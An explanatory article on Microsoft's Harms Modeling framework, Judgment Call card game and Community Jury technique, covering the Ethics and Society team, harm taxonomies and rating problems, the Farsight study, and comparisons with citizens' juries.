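# Microsoft's Harms Modeling framework and Community Jury technique

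## The Ethics and Society team and its toolkit

Harms Modeling and Community Jury are methods for finding out how a technology could hurt people while its makers can still change it. Harms Modeling is a structured exercise in which a product team lists and rates the ways its technology could do harm. A Community Jury is a moderated session in which people affected by the technology question the product team, deliberate and propose changes. Both come from Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, which published them in a "responsible innovation" toolkit within the documentation for Azure, the company's cloud service. The third tool in the set was a card game called Judgment Call. Microsoft closed the team in March 2023.

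Microsoft's interest in such methods goes back to 2016, when it released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, and people manipulated it into posting abusive comments. Microsoft apologized, and according to the World Economic Forum's *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech* (2021), the episode led to the AI principles that the company established in 2018: fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency, inclusion, and accountability. These principles leave open what the designer of, say, a speech recognizer should do differently, and the Ethics and Society team worked on that question.

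### The team and the Office of Responsible AI

Mira Lane, who led the team, had studied mathematics and computer science and had worked as a developer, program manager and designer. In the TWIML AI podcast episode *Human-Centered Design with Mira Lane* (2019), she said she came back from a sabbatical uneasy about where technology was heading. Microsoft's AI and Research group, which was turning laboratory work into products, offered her a job as a design manager, and she accepted on condition that the work include ethics.

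The team peaked in 2020 at roughly 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers, according to *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, Platformer's newsletter report on the closure. It also employed psychologists and user researchers, and Lane said the team spent much of its time talking to people a product would affect. The team was part of the engineering organization behind Microsoft's speech, language and vision technologies, so its members worked alongside the people writing the software.

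Most of that work was confidential, but Lane described one case. Microsoft was developing a device for meeting rooms that recognized who was present and transcribed what they said. As a manager, she liked the idea. The team then interviewed people about it, paying attention to those it might affect differently, such as introverts, women, minorities and junior staff. The interviews supported earlier research showing that people behave differently when a device monitors them, and that the change is larger for women, minorities and junior employees, some of whom may talk less. The team shared this with the product group and pressed for an opt-in design that put privacy first. While the engineers kept building, the team developed alternatives for them to try. Lane did not say which version Microsoft chose, and Microsoft sponsored the podcast series, so the case is better evidence of how the team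 worked than of how much influence it had.

The Office of Responsible AI had a different job. Natasha Crampton, who heads it, wrote for Microsoft in May 2023 that the office had existed since 2019 and that one of its main responsibilities was to build and coordinate the company's governance structure. In a training course on AI governance, Microsoft says the office sets company-wide rules, prepares staff and customers to adopt responsible practices, reviews sensitive uses, and helps shape public policy.

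A former member of the Ethics and Society team told Platformer that people would look at the principles coming out of the office and not see how they applied to them. The team's job was to show them, and also "to create rules in areas where there were none". The usual summary, that the office wrote the rules and the team showed product groups how to apply them, is therefore mostly right, but it leaves out the team's role in creating rules.

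Lane had given much the same account four years earlier. She said that few people resisted on grounds of profit, and that product people asked her how to do it and how to do it at scale. She thought a company needed both a corporate body and an engineering team working on ethics. Without the engineering team, the corporate body's work could become public relations. Without the corporate body, engineers would develop scattered practices that didn't collectively fulfill the company's principles. The corporate body she had in mind at the time was Aether, a committee that advises Microsoft's leadership on AI.

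The team apparently lacked formal authority. Lane described its output as recommendations, and she invited product groups that disagreed to come back with their own evidence. When the World Economic Forum described Microsoft's governance structure in 2021, it named three central bodies: Aether, the Office of Responsible AI, and an engineering group called RAISE. It did not list the Ethics and Society team, although the same article praised Judgment Call and Community Jury. A team without formal authority depends on other people wanting to use what it makes, which helps explain why this one put so much work into tools.

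### The launch of the toolkit

The team's leader, probably still Lane, announced the toolkit in *Responsible innovation*, an article on Microsoft's design site. The article appeared no earlier than November 2019, the date on one of its photographs, and probably before February 2021, when the World Economic Forum was already writing about Community Jury.

The article is addressed to designers, a term its author used broadly for anyone who makes considered decisions about how to build something, including engineers and psychologists. She complained that traditional design schools do not teach ethics and that people seldom think of ethics as a design problem. She warned that technologies could injure people, undermine democracies and erode human rights.

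Her remedy was to train what she called moral imagination, the habit of thinking through the social consequences of what one is making. Geoff Keeling and colleagues, who use role play with product and engineering teams for a similar purpose, define the term more exactly as the capacity to notice that one's own view of a decision is limited and to imagine other perspectives that raise new considerations. A team can do the first without the second, since engineers may know they are missing something and still have no idea what it is. The toolkit was meant to supply the prompts. She compared moral imagination to a muscle that takes time to build, though she offered no evidence that repeated exercises build it.

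She wrote that the team did not have all the answers, asked readers for comments and promised to add further practices regularly. Microsoft was similarly modest on the toolkit's front page in the Azure documentation, also titled *Responsible innovation*, where it said it was sharing the material "as an early-stage practice for feedback and learning". That wording was still there in 2024, above the same three tools.

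### Threat modeling and Value Sensitive Design

Two older ideas lie behind the toolkit, one from computer security and one from academic research on design.

Threat modeling means working out, before a system ships, how someone could attack it. Engineers draw the system's parts and the data moving between them, then mark the trust boundaries, where data passes from something they do not control to something they do. A web form is one example, since a stranger can type anything into it. At each boundary, they ask what an attacker could do, such as read other people's records, pose as another user, or flood the service until it stops. Then they judge how likely and how damaging each attack would be and decide which defenses to build. Changing the design at this stage is much easier than repairing a product that customers already depend on.

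Lane complained in 2019 that engineers asked hostile questions about their systems only when considering security. They asked how an outsider might bring a service down, but not how someone could use a working service to harm a community or how the service might do harm by accident. Harms Modeling extends this questioning to both kinds of harm, and Microsoft called it the "ethical equivalent" of threat modeling in the launch article.

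The comparison makes sense as a way to win over engineers, since threat modeling is now a standard part of software development, but it describes the method only loosely. Threat modeling assumes an adversary trying to cross a boundary, whereas a speech recognizer that works badly for women fails them without any attack, while running as its makers built it. Security engineers also tend to agree on what counts as a successful attack and can often test for one, but harm is harder to define. The launch article's author observed that colleagues may think they agree on what the word means and later discover that they don't, which is why the team drew up a common taxonomy of harms. She conceded that the exercise was more art than science.

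Value Sensitive Design, an academic approach developed by Batya Friedman and colleagues, starts from the premise that a technology supports some human values and hinders others, whether or not its makers considered this. Designers who follow it ask from the start who the technology affects, what those people value, and how it could hurt them. Its methods include interviews about values, written scenarios and mock-ups.

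The whole toolkit distinguishes between direct stakeholders, who use a technology, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. With the meeting-room device, a manager who reads the transcript is a direct stakeholder. An absent colleague whom the others discussed on the record is an indirect one, and ordinary user research would probably never reach her because she is not a user. Asking what people value then reveals conflicts. The manager wants a reliable record of who agreed to do what, while a junior employee wants to try out a half-formed idea without having it recorded. Value Sensitive Design does not settle whose interest should prevail, but it makes a product group more likely to notice that it is choosing between them.

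### Judgment Call

The card game turns these questions into an exercise a team can do in an afternoon. Players choose a real or fictional product and list its stakeholders, including people who are unable to use it at all. UXP2's *Judgment Call The Game*, an entry in a catalog of ethics methods for designers, describes how each player then draws three cards, which give a stakeholder, one of Microsoft's AI principles and a star rating. The player writes the product review that this person would leave, based on that principle and rating, and the group shares and discusses the reviews. In Lane's example from an early form of the game, a woman using voice recognition in a car leaves one star because she had to yell and the system still did not recognize her. Since the rating comes from the deck, a player who is proud of the product may have to explain why somebody hates it. According to the launch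 article, the game format also matters because many people avoid conflict by instinct, and a game gives them a safe place for an awkward conversation.

Judgment Call is older than the toolkit. *Judgment Call the Game* (Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy, 2019), presented at a conference on interactive systems in June 2019, describes it as a combination of Value Sensitive Design and design fiction. Design fiction means inventing an object from an imagined future, in this case the review, so that people have something concrete to argue about.

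People outside Microsoft have also taken up Judgment Call. A European smart-farming project, IoF2020, adapted it for food and agriculture. Its *Review Break Game Rules* call for three to eight players and 60 to 90 minutes. The adaptation has new value cards based on European criteria for innovation: ethical acceptability, sustainability and social desirability. One sample scenario concerns a sensor that tracks wine in transit. A small wine trader likes the general idea but finds the cost of joining too high, and complains that the new transparency reveals more transport problems without making clear who should deal with them. The rules also explain that a hacker might give a product five stars because they are delighted at the chance to break in. They end by suggesting that the written cards be passed to whoever is responsible for developing the product. More recently, *Ethics Training Agents*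 (2026) cited Judgment Call among the role-playing methods for teaching ethics. This uptake is good evidence that the format transfers easily to other settings, but it reveals little about whether the game improves products.

### Imagined stakeholders and real ones

In Judgment Call, people who work on the product invented the wine trader and the woman in the car. In a Harms Modeling exercise, the product team also has to imagine who might suffer and how. Both tools can therefore miss harms outside the team's experience. If nobody in the room has ever struggled to make a machine understand their voice, the problem may not occur to anyone, however conscientiously they fill in the cards.

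The launch article's author acknowledged this, writing that the game was no substitute for solid user research and that a team might not be representative enough to imagine every harmful consequence. She added that people's own experience limits their moral imagination, however often they exercise it. Her example was a brilliant designer of car safety systems who has probably never felt what it is like to drive a school bus with 30 children on board.

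Community Jury is the only one of the three tools that brings in people from outside. Jurors hear directly from the engineers and designers, and the people who make decisions about the product hear what the jurors value and worry about. In the 2019 interview, Lane had already said she wanted diverse voices in the process, especially people who would object to what her colleagues were doing. The other two tools rely on imagination, so they can also cover stakeholders whom no company would invite to a jury, such as hackers.

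## How Harms Modeling works and how it performed in a test

Harms Modeling is a form, unlike Judgment Call, which is a game. The team fills it in with ratings and uses them to decide what to fix first.

Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm*, the main guide to the exercise, attributes human rights violations to a lack of awareness among well-meaning people as well as to malicious use. One person can do the exercise alone, but Microsoft recommends a group of developers, data scientists, designers, user researchers and business decision-makers.

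### From purpose to harm description statements

The team first defines the technology's purpose by stating what problem it solves, what it makes newly possible, and for whom. Next, it describes the use cases and the settings in which people will probably use the technology. Then it lists the stakeholders, both customers and non-customers. It asks the Value Sensitive Design questions about their values and how they could be harmed, and it asks how they should benefit.

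Microsoft divides stakeholders into four groups:

- Project sponsors back the project and make the decisions. Their values appear in its strategy and goals.
- Tech builders design and develop it, and bring their own ethical and professional standards.
- Direct and indirect stakeholders include users, clients and bystanders, and even past or future generations. Microsoft also allows for places, such as historic buildings and sacred spaces.
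- Marginalized populations include children, older adults, LGBTQ+ people and ethnic minorities, who often suffer unusual or disproportionate consequences.

The groups overlap, since a child who uses a product belongs to two of them. The last group probably works best as a second pass through the list, in which the team looks for people it has counted only as "users".

The team then writes harm description statements, which are fill-in-the-blank sentences that name a feature, a use, a stakeholder and the harm that could follow. Microsoft suggests four versions, which the table applies to an invented résumé screener that ranks 10,000 applicants a month for a large employer and wrongly rejects 2% of them, or 200 people.

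| Version | What the team supposes | Statement for the résumé screener |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | A customer uses the feature as planned | If an employer used the ranking to choose whom to interview, then applicants could experience rejection with no explanation and no way to contest it. |
| Unintended use | A user tries the feature on another task | If a manager tried to use the ranking to choose whom to lay off, then employees could lose their jobs over a score meant for job applicants. |
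| System error | The feature fails during its planned use | If the ranking failed to work properly when an employer was choosing whom to interview, then qualified applicants could lose the chance of a job. |
| Misuse | A malicious actor exploits the feature | A recruiter who wants a young workforce could use the graduation-date filter to deny older applicants an interview. |

The 200 wrongly rejected people appear only in the system error statement. A team that stopped at that statement would work on accuracy, but even a perfectly accurate screener would leave rejected applicants without an explanation. Engineers are therefore most likely to skip the intended use statement, which is perhaps the most useful one for this product.

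### The ten types of harm

To help teams think of harms, Microsoft provides a taxonomy of four categories and ten types. The names in the table below come from Microsoft's sample assessment form. The detailed examples were on a companion page called *Types of harm*, which was not in Microsoft's contents list for Azure architecture in April 2026. Most of the examples here come from a condensed version of the taxonomy that the designer John Maeda wrote and posted on GitHub (johnmaeda, 2023). The rest come from *List of Harms*, an online catalog adapted from Microsoft's framework.

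| Category | Type of harm | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of injury | Physical or infrastructure damage | A healthcare agent misdiagnoses a patient. An automatic door fails to detect a wheelchair. |
| | Emotional or psychological distress | Someone monitors a former partner through a connected device. A person relies on a chatbot instead of a trained counselor. |
| Denial of consequential services | Opportunity loss | A hiring system recommends fewer candidates with female names. |
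| | Economic loss | A lender charges higher rates in low-income areas. A company pays destitute people for their biometric data. |
| Infringement on human rights | Dignity loss | A fitness app reveals a user's location on social media. Overlays on drone footage make it easier to forget that the figures are people. |
| | Liberty loss | A court does not explain an automated prison sentence to the accused. |
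| | Privacy loss | Task-tracking software infers an extramarital affair. A teenager's posts stay searchable into adulthood. |
| | Environmental impact | Mining for rare earths displaces local people. Discarded devices leak toxins into the water supply. |
| Erosion of social and democratic structures | Manipulation | Synthetic speech in a political leader's voice sways an election. |
| | Social detriment | An image search for "CEO" reinforces a stereotype. Pilots who rely on instruments lose manual skills. |

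The dignity examples are from *List of Harms* because Maeda's version mistakenly repeats the four entries for economic loss, including credit discrimination and differential pricing, under dignity loss. Someone using his file might therefore never consider humiliation.

The boundaries between types are loose. Wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant is an opportunity loss, but it also costs her income, and if the screener makes this mistake more often with women, it adds to a social inequality. In Microsoft's taxonomy, the unexplained rejection in the first statement is a loss of effective remedy, which comes under liberty. Microsoft invites teams to adapt the categories and add their own. The loose boundaries matter little while a team is looking for ideas, but they matter more if someone later counts the entries to judge how dangerous a product is.

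### Rating the harms

For each type of harm, the team rates severity, scale, probability and frequency, and arrives at an overall "harm potential". Microsoft's launch article instead lists severity, impact, frequency and likelihood. Neither the article nor the guide defines these terms. Presumably severity is how badly each person suffers, scale is how many people suffer, probability is how likely the harm is to happen at all, and frequency is how often it will recur.

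Microsoft's sample form shows only the final ratings, which are high for emotional distress, privacy loss and manipulation, moderate for dignity loss and social detriment, and low for the other five types of harm. A note describes the result as a qualitative assessment that informs which mitigations take priority. Neither the form nor the guide gives a rule for combining four ratings into one.

The résumé screener shows how much this leaves open. Suppose two members of the product team rate the wrongful rejections. The first rates their severity as moderate, because most applicants apply to several employers, and their scale as small, because they affect only 2% of applicants. The second points out that 200 people a month is 2,400 a year, and that the rejections should be compared with the number of qualified applicants, since most applicants were never going to get an interview. If 1,000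 of the 10,000 monthly applicants are qualified, the screener wrongly rejects one in five of them. She also rates the severity as high, because other employers may buy the same product and reject the same people. Both raters are reasonable, and they disagree partly because nobody has told them whether scale means a share of applicants or a number of people.

They do agree about the manager who uses the ranking for layoffs. That use would be very bad for the employees concerned, but it would affect few people and is unlikely to happen, let alone often. The next table shows the results of two possible rules for combining the ratings, with low scored as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3. The scores and rules are illustrative and do not come from Microsoft.

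| Harm | Rater | Severity | Scale | Probability | Frequency | Average | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejection | First | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Wrongful rejection | Second | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Layoffs based on the ranking | Both | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |

Averaging the ratings puts the layoffs well below the wrongful rejections, whichever rater's scores the team uses, while taking the highest rating makes every harm equally urgent. Averaging also favors routine harms, because an error that happens every month scores high on both probability and frequency. If the team chooses its rule before it starts rating, it at least can't choose one because it suits the launch date.

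Other organizations have tried to define the scores more precisely. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US policy institute, drew up very similar tables of harms to help regulators identify the most consequential uses of AI. It scores each type of harm from 1 to 5 and describes what qualifies for a 1 or a 5. For opportunity loss, a system gets a 5 if its makers have not addressed bias at any stage, or if it is known for being biased, and a 1 if they have dealt with bias adequately. Descriptions like these would probably bring the two raters' scores closer together. But the scores reflect precautions more than damage, so a screener whose makers had worked hard on bias could get a 1 and still reject 200 qualified people a month.

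*Identify potential harms*, Microsoft's later training material on generative AI, uses only likelihood and impact to rank harms. In its example, a kitchen assistant might give someone a recipe for a lethal poison or tell a cook to take the chicken out too soon. The poison is worse, but wrong cooking times will come up far more often. Microsoft says the ranking "can be subjective" and leaves it to the development team to discuss, with policy or legal experts if necessary. Testers then try to provoke each harm, which gives the team some evidence of how likely it is. The Harms Modeling guide has no such step, and Microsoft was still calling Harms Modeling "an informal framework" in 2026.

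### The Farsight study

In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested part of Harms Modeling against their own software. They ran the study at Google with 42 employees who had experience writing prompts for language models. Half were software engineers. On average, the participants rated their knowledge of responsible AI at about 2.6 out of 5.

Farsight appears beside the window where someone writes a prompt. It displays news reports of AI failures relevant to the planned application, along with possible uses and harms written by a language model. People can also edit and extend a diagram that branches from the application to its uses, then stakeholders, then harms. A reduced version, Farsight Lite, has no diagram.

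For comparison, the researchers compiled a document called the Envisioning Guide. It combined Microsoft's four-step workflow and its questions about stakeholders and uses with a taxonomy of 20 harms by Shelby and colleagues. Participants did not use Microsoft's ten types of harm or its ratings. They also worked one at a time with a researcher, although Microsoft recommends working in a group. The study therefore tested only the steps and questions from Microsoft's framework, in a setting that did not suit them especially well. Wang and colleagues also said they did not intend to isolate the effect of any one resource.

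Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing harms that an email summarizer could cause, without help. They then spent up to 25 minutes using one of the three tools to consider harms from software that detects toxic text, with 14 people assigned to each tool. Finally, they listed harms from an article summarizer, again without help. Comparing the first and last tasks was meant to show whether the tool had taught them anything.

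| Tool | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|
| Envisioning Guide | −0.14 |
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |

The guide's figure amounts to about two fewer harms across all 14 people, which is effectively no change. Three participants listed fewer harms than before, and Wang and colleagues suspected that the guide had tired them out. The gains for both versions of Farsight were statistically significant, but the researchers tested each change against zero, not against the changes in the other groups. They also measured the change only once, straight after the session, so it is unknown whether any effect lasted.

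The researchers also compared the harms people listed while using the tools. Of the 42 participants, 28 went on to use a second tool on a math tutoring application, so each of them had used both the guide and one version of Farsight. They listed about four more harms with Farsight or Farsight Lite than with the guide. This result deserves less weight because the Farsight totals include harms that the language model wrote, and approving a harm is easier than thinking of one. The researchers did tell participants to keep only the harms they agreed with and would report to colleagues.

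To compare the quality of the harms, seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the study, rated how likely and how severe each harm was without knowing which tool had produced it. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the tools on either measure. But the raters barely agreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, averaged 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. One harm, damage to journalists' reputations from a wrong summary, received likelihood scores of 1, 4 and 3 on a four-point scale. Wang and colleagues concluded that the quality of the harms had stayed the same, but ratings this inconsistent could easily have hidden a real difference.

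The disagreement is also a reason for caution about Harms Modeling itself, which involves four ratings where the study used two. A product team can discuss its disagreements, which the study's raters did not do, but discussion might produce agreement without making the ratings more accurate.

The study's recordings show more benefit from the guide than the counts do. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and at first most started from what might go wrong inside the software, such as a bad summary or a data leak. After using any of the three tools, more of them started from who would use the feature and for what. The effect was strongest with Farsight and weakest with the guide. But the guide did slightly more than Farsight Lite to make people consider indirect stakeholders and high-stakes uses, such as medicine and law. Part of its lead on indirect stakeholders may be due to chance,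 since more of the Farsight Lite group had considered them from the start. Several participants said they had adopted the guide's structure, and some began to think more about underrepresented groups. So the guide seems to have changed what people thought about without lengthening their lists, which has some value for an engineer who has never considered anyone but the customer.

Farsight's makers designed the comparison and did much of the rating, so the size of its advantage warrants some caution. But they hid the tools' identities from the raters and reported the results that did not favor Farsight.

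### Drafting harms with a language model

Maeda's file was an attempt to automate the exercise. He wrote it in April 2023 as a draft prompt for Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's software for connecting language models to applications. The user describes a proposed service, the people who would use it and the reputation of the company behind it. The prompt contains the taxonomy and instructions for the model to rate each type of harm from very low to very high on severity, scale, probability and frequency. The model also has to give an overall harm potential, a worst-case example and a short justification.

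Maeda asked for an overall score that "depends upon" the four ratings, but he didn't say how. Microsoft doesn't give a rule either, so the model has to make one up. The finished table could make uncertain judgments look settled. With the résumé screener, for example, the model might rate the scale of wrongful rejection as low, and the team would never discuss whether to count all applicants or only the qualified ones.

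In Farsight, by contrast, the model drafts uses, stakeholders and harms, and people delete, rewrite or add to them and rate the severity themselves. In the study, this often led people to think of harms that the model had not suggested. One participant read the model's suggestions that moderators could use the toxic-text detector to find abusive posts and that hate groups could use it to find recruits. The participant combined these two uses and added that the hate groups might send moderators death threats. Another read that the detector could unfairly reject job applicants and realized that it could also undermine the employer's efforts to hire a more diverse staff.

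Some of the suggestions were far-fetched. For the math tutor, Farsight sometimes proposed that scammers would use it to explain complex investment schemes to their victims. Some participants found such suggestions interesting and others thought them useless, though a few said that even an implausible idea helped them think more widely. The study's examples came from PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model that newer models have long since surpassed, so complaints about their quality may no longer apply. Wang and colleagues also warned that a model may direct attention to the harms it tends to generate and away from others, a problem that better-written suggestions would not solve.

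Some participants also felt anxious or overwhelmed because Farsight listed so many harms and offered no way to prevent them. One argued that people have an "empathy quota", and that using it up on a list could displace more useful work. After the study, the researchers added links to safety resources, which appear when a user exports the harms.

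## How a Community Jury works and how it differs from a citizens' jury

The jurors in a Community Jury come from outside the product team, unlike the people who fill in a Harms Modeling form. Jurors therefore have to learn about the product before they can object to particular features or suggest changes.

### A session step by step

The team starts by choosing jurors, who Microsoft's launch article says should represent the diversity of the community the technology will serve. Some of the listed characteristics are standard in public consultations, such as age, gender identity, race and ethnicity. Others suit a company that sells speech and vision software: difficulties with speech, sight or mobility, introversion, and a "privacy index", presumably a measure of how much someone worries about privacy. Introverts may be reluctant to criticize a product in front of the people who built it,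 so including them makes more work for the moderator.

Engineers, designers and project managers from the product team attend, along with any other specialists who can answer detailed questions. They explain the product, and the jurors question them. A neutral moderator then leads the brainstorming and deliberation, and the jurors and the product team work out solutions together. With the résumé screener, for example, a juror might ask why rejected applicants get no explanation. If an engineer replied that the screener doesn't produce reasons for its rankings, the group might propose letting applicants ask a recruiter to read their résumé.

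Microsoft recommends that sessions last at least 1.5 to 3 hours, so that jurors have time to absorb unfamiliar material and work on solutions. On the Azure overview page, Microsoft says that jurors give feedback on use cases and product design, and that the project team can work with researchers to identify what stakeholders value. Neither the page nor the article specifies who should write up the results or whether jurors should check the wording, and neither mentions paying jurors or sending them material in advance. Both descriptions are short, so Microsoft may have had more to say on these points.

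Microsoft distinguishes a Community Jury from a focus group or market research because jurors and the product team talk to each other directly. In a focus group, participants usually react to questions that the company has chosen, and a researcher reports their answers to the product team. But the difference depends on how the team runs the session. If engineers present for an hour and the jurors then just give their opinions, the session is effectively a focus group.

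### Comparison with the citizens' jury

Ned Crosby invented the citizens' jury in 1971, according to the Center for New Democratic Processes (formerly the Jefferson Center), which he founded. He believed that ordinary people could find good solutions to public problems if they had enough information, resources and time. Jurors hear witnesses, deliberate and make recommendations, usually to a public authority. Citizens' assemblies and citizens' panels grew out of the method.

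The table compares Microsoft's version with the guidance in the Jefferson Center's *Components of a Citizens Jury* and in the *Public Participation Guide* from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The entry on payment also draws on the Jefferson Center's *Citizens Juries in Our Government*.

| Feature | Citizens' jury | Community Jury |
|---|---|---|
| Panel size | 15 to 24 people at the Jefferson Center, occasionally 12; 8 to 12 in the EPA guide | No stated number |
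| Selection | Random, usually balanced to resemble the community | Diverse, with no mention of random selection |
| Length | Three to six days at the Jefferson Center; two to four in the EPA guide | At least 1.5 to 3 hours |
| Witnesses | Background experts and advocates of particular positions | Members of the product team and other subject experts |
| Moderation | Independent or specially trained moderators; at the Jefferson Center, jurors also judge the staff's fairness every day | A neutral moderator |
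| Payment | A stipend or fee, to make it easier to take part | No mention |
| Result | Recommendations from the jurors, in their own words at the Jefferson Center | Feedback, and solutions worked out with the product team |
| Sponsor's duty | Follow the recommendations or explain why not, in the EPA guide | No mention |

Microsoft's Community Jury keeps the diverse panel, the questioning of experts and the neutral moderator of a citizens' jury, but shortens the hearings from days to hours. Microsoft's descriptions of the technique leave out random selection of jurors, witnesses with opposing views and any duty to respond to the jury.

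The lack of random selection is the easiest difference to defend. The EPA recommends random selection partly to stop strong advocates from lobbying for a place on the jury. A company is tempted instead to invite people who already like its products, and random selection would help with that too. But random selection is a poor way to find people with unusual problems. Suppose a speech recognizer fails for people with a condition that affects one person in 100. A random panel of 12 would have only about an 11% chance of including at least one of them, and a panel of 24 about 21%. A team that deliberately recruits people with speech difficulties is much more likely to hear about the failure.

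Losing the sponsor's duty to respond is more serious. The EPA says that most agencies agree in advance to carry out the jury's decision, and that an agency that doesn't should explain why in detail. A sponsor can remain answerable for months, as a jury in Moers, Germany, shows. Mehr Demokratie's *‘That's exactly what we need’* describes how 46 randomly selected residents spent 32 hours in November 2025 discussing how citizens should take part in the town's politics. They presented their report to the mayor in December, the city council discussed the jury in March, and jurors brought their recommendations to another council meeting in May.

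A company could hold a Community Jury and then release the product unchanged. A written answer to each proposal would probably take a product team only a few hours, though it would be unreasonable to expect a company to let a dozen people decide what it sells.

### When the makers are the witnesses

The choice of witnesses matters because what they talk about affects what jurors conclude. *Researching Public Trust in Datafication* (Kennedy, Steedman and Jones, 2022) describes a one-day jury in which the experts came from the research team, much as they come from the product team in Microsoft's technique. In the summer of 2019, the researchers asked 12 people what would make data-driven systems trustworthy. Kennedy spoke about the benefits and risks of these systems, Jones about ways of managing data, and Steedman moderated.

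The jurors drew up 11 criteria before hearing from either expert. Kennedy then described five benefits and five risks in 20 minutes. The last risk was that people defer to data-driven systems because the systems seem objective, and it took up most of the question time. Afterward the jurors added six criteria, and the researchers traced four of them to that risk. One was that data should inform decisions but not make them.

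None of the six new criteria was in the top five when the jurors ranked the whole list at the end of the morning. But the final list of five they agreed on that afternoon included human fail-safes, an idea they had added after Kennedy's talk. The talk probably led to that item's inclusion, but the jurors' own priorities were still mainly transparency and control.

In the afternoon, the jurors also ranked five ways of managing personal data, including the usual one, in which companies control it under their terms of service. This had been by far the least popular option in the researchers' earlier survey, but the jurors ranked it third. Kennedy and colleagues attribute the difference to the jury's long discussion of how hard the alternatives would be to introduce. The jurors' judgment may well have been better informed. But engineers know why a change to their product would be difficult, and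 jurors who hear only from them may accept a design they would otherwise have rejected.

Evidence can bias a jury even when it is true. Kennedy and colleagues also cite a jury on explanations of AI decisions, where the UK's data protection regulator acknowledged that jurors had heard about the accuracy of AI systems but not their limitations. This may have led them to undervalue explanations. Similarly, an engineer could truthfully tell a jury that the résumé screener wrongly rejects only 2% of applicants, and jurors would have to know to ask what share of qualified applicants that is.

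In a Community Jury, the product team testifies, helps work out the solutions, and then decides which to adopt. Kennedy and Jones, by contrast, attended only the sessions in which they spoke.

A technology company can pay for a jury without supplying the witnesses. The RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology* describes a jury that Google's AI company DeepMind funded in 2018 and the RSA, a British charity, designed and ran. Between 25 and 29 people met over four days to decide under what conditions, if any, it was appropriate to use automated decision systems. They heard 24 witnesses, whom the RSA chose with the help of an independent advisory group. The jurors wanted outside audits and a right to appeal against automated decisions, but they were open to using the technology to decide on pay rises and promotions. The RSA also held two workshops with young men from ethnic minorities,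 because it thought a representative jury might drown out their experiences.

That kind of jury is expensive. Each juror who attended throughout received £355, plus travel, meals and accommodation. But a product team could adopt parts of it cheaply. For the résumé screener, it could invite an employment lawyer or someone from a disability organization to speak after the engineers. It could also have the jurors write down their concerns before anyone from the company speaks, as Kennedy and colleagues did in the morning. Comparing those lists with ones written after the presentation would show how the jurors' concerns had changed.

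### The Brussels jury on AI and electricity

Independent witnesses are of limited help when nobody knows how the technology will work. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a jury that considered how AI might distribute electricity during a brownout, when there is too little power for everyone. The system was hypothetical, with no data, algorithm or plan for its use.

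The organizers recruited 100 potential jurors through online and street campaigns and selected 20, using an algorithm to balance the sample. They scheduled three eight-hour weekend sessions and paid the jurors. Even so, only 14 people came to the first session, 12 to the second and 9 to the third.

About a third of the process was for learning. A computer scientist and a legal scholar gave evidence, but no one from the local energy-sharing groups did, partly for logistical reasons and partly because of the organizers' assumptions about who counted as an expert. The jurors wrote stories about good and bad futures and illustrated them with an image generator. In another exercise, they had to decide which of two fictional households should have priority for electricity. They found this difficult, and the discussion suggested that some such choices might be too complex for an AI system to make.

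The Brussels organizers had told facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether to use AI at all, since the research project was about AI. One juror complained in a questionnaire that there was "no debate about if AI is necessary". The RSA had left that possibility open by including "if any" in its own jury question. A product team with a budget and a release date would probably be tempted to discourage the question too.

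The jury produced seven principles. For example, the system must guarantee everyone's primary needs, and it must not cut off anyone's supply without checking their situation. Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that the list resembles the abstract principles that experts produce without consulting the public. They think this is partly because the jury met early in the system's development, when nobody could answer the jurors' repeated questions about what data it would use and how it would make decisions. The case shows that a jury can meet for three long days and still not give specific advice, though one jury can't show how much a more developed system would have helped.

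### The case for a short session

Citizens' juries take months to plan and can be expensive, according to the EPA. The RSA observes that businesses racing their competitors don't feel able to slow down for public consultation. A product team that insisted on a full citizens' jury might hold it too late or not at all, but it could arrange a three-hour session while the design can still change. A short session is also easier to attend for people who care for children or work shifts. Holding only one session prevents dropouts between sessions, though a jury can still lose members before it begins, as the Brussels jury lost 6 of the 20 selected.

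Kennedy and colleagues' morning session lasted 2 hours and 50 minutes, with a coffee break. It included an hour's discussion of four technologies, the expert's talk, questions, two drafts of the criteria and a ranking. A Community Jury on a single product could plausibly do as much in three hours.

In an hour and a half, the same introduction, talk and questions would take 50 minutes, leaving only 40 for the jurors to discuss their concerns and work out solutions. Even three hours would give them no chance to check what the engineers had told them or to come back with better questions. The RSA's jurors had weeks between sessions, and they started each new one by reviewing a summary of their conclusions so far.

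A Community Jury probably works best when the team has something to show but has not committed to a design. Jurors for Microsoft's meeting-room device, for example, could have compared a version that recorded everybody by default with one that recorded only people who had agreed. That would have given them more to discuss than the Brussels jury had. A team could also hold several short sessions with different groups, perhaps for less than the cost of one full citizens' jury.

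### The record of use

The World Economic Forum praised Community Jury in 2021, but no public account of a session appears to exist. The photograph in the launch article may show a citizens' jury rather than a Community Jury. Its caption reads "Community Jury or Citizen's Jury in the UK" and credits Involve, a British organization that promotes public deliberation.

The OECD includes the method in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. In January 2026, the entry, *Responsible innovation toolkit*, listed no use cases. The catalogue relies on users to submit them, so their absence is weak evidence that nobody had held a Community Jury. Companies also have good reason not to publicize a session on an unreleased product, and most of the Ethics and Society team's work was confidential. Some product teams may well have used the method, but outsiders cannot check whether it changed a product.

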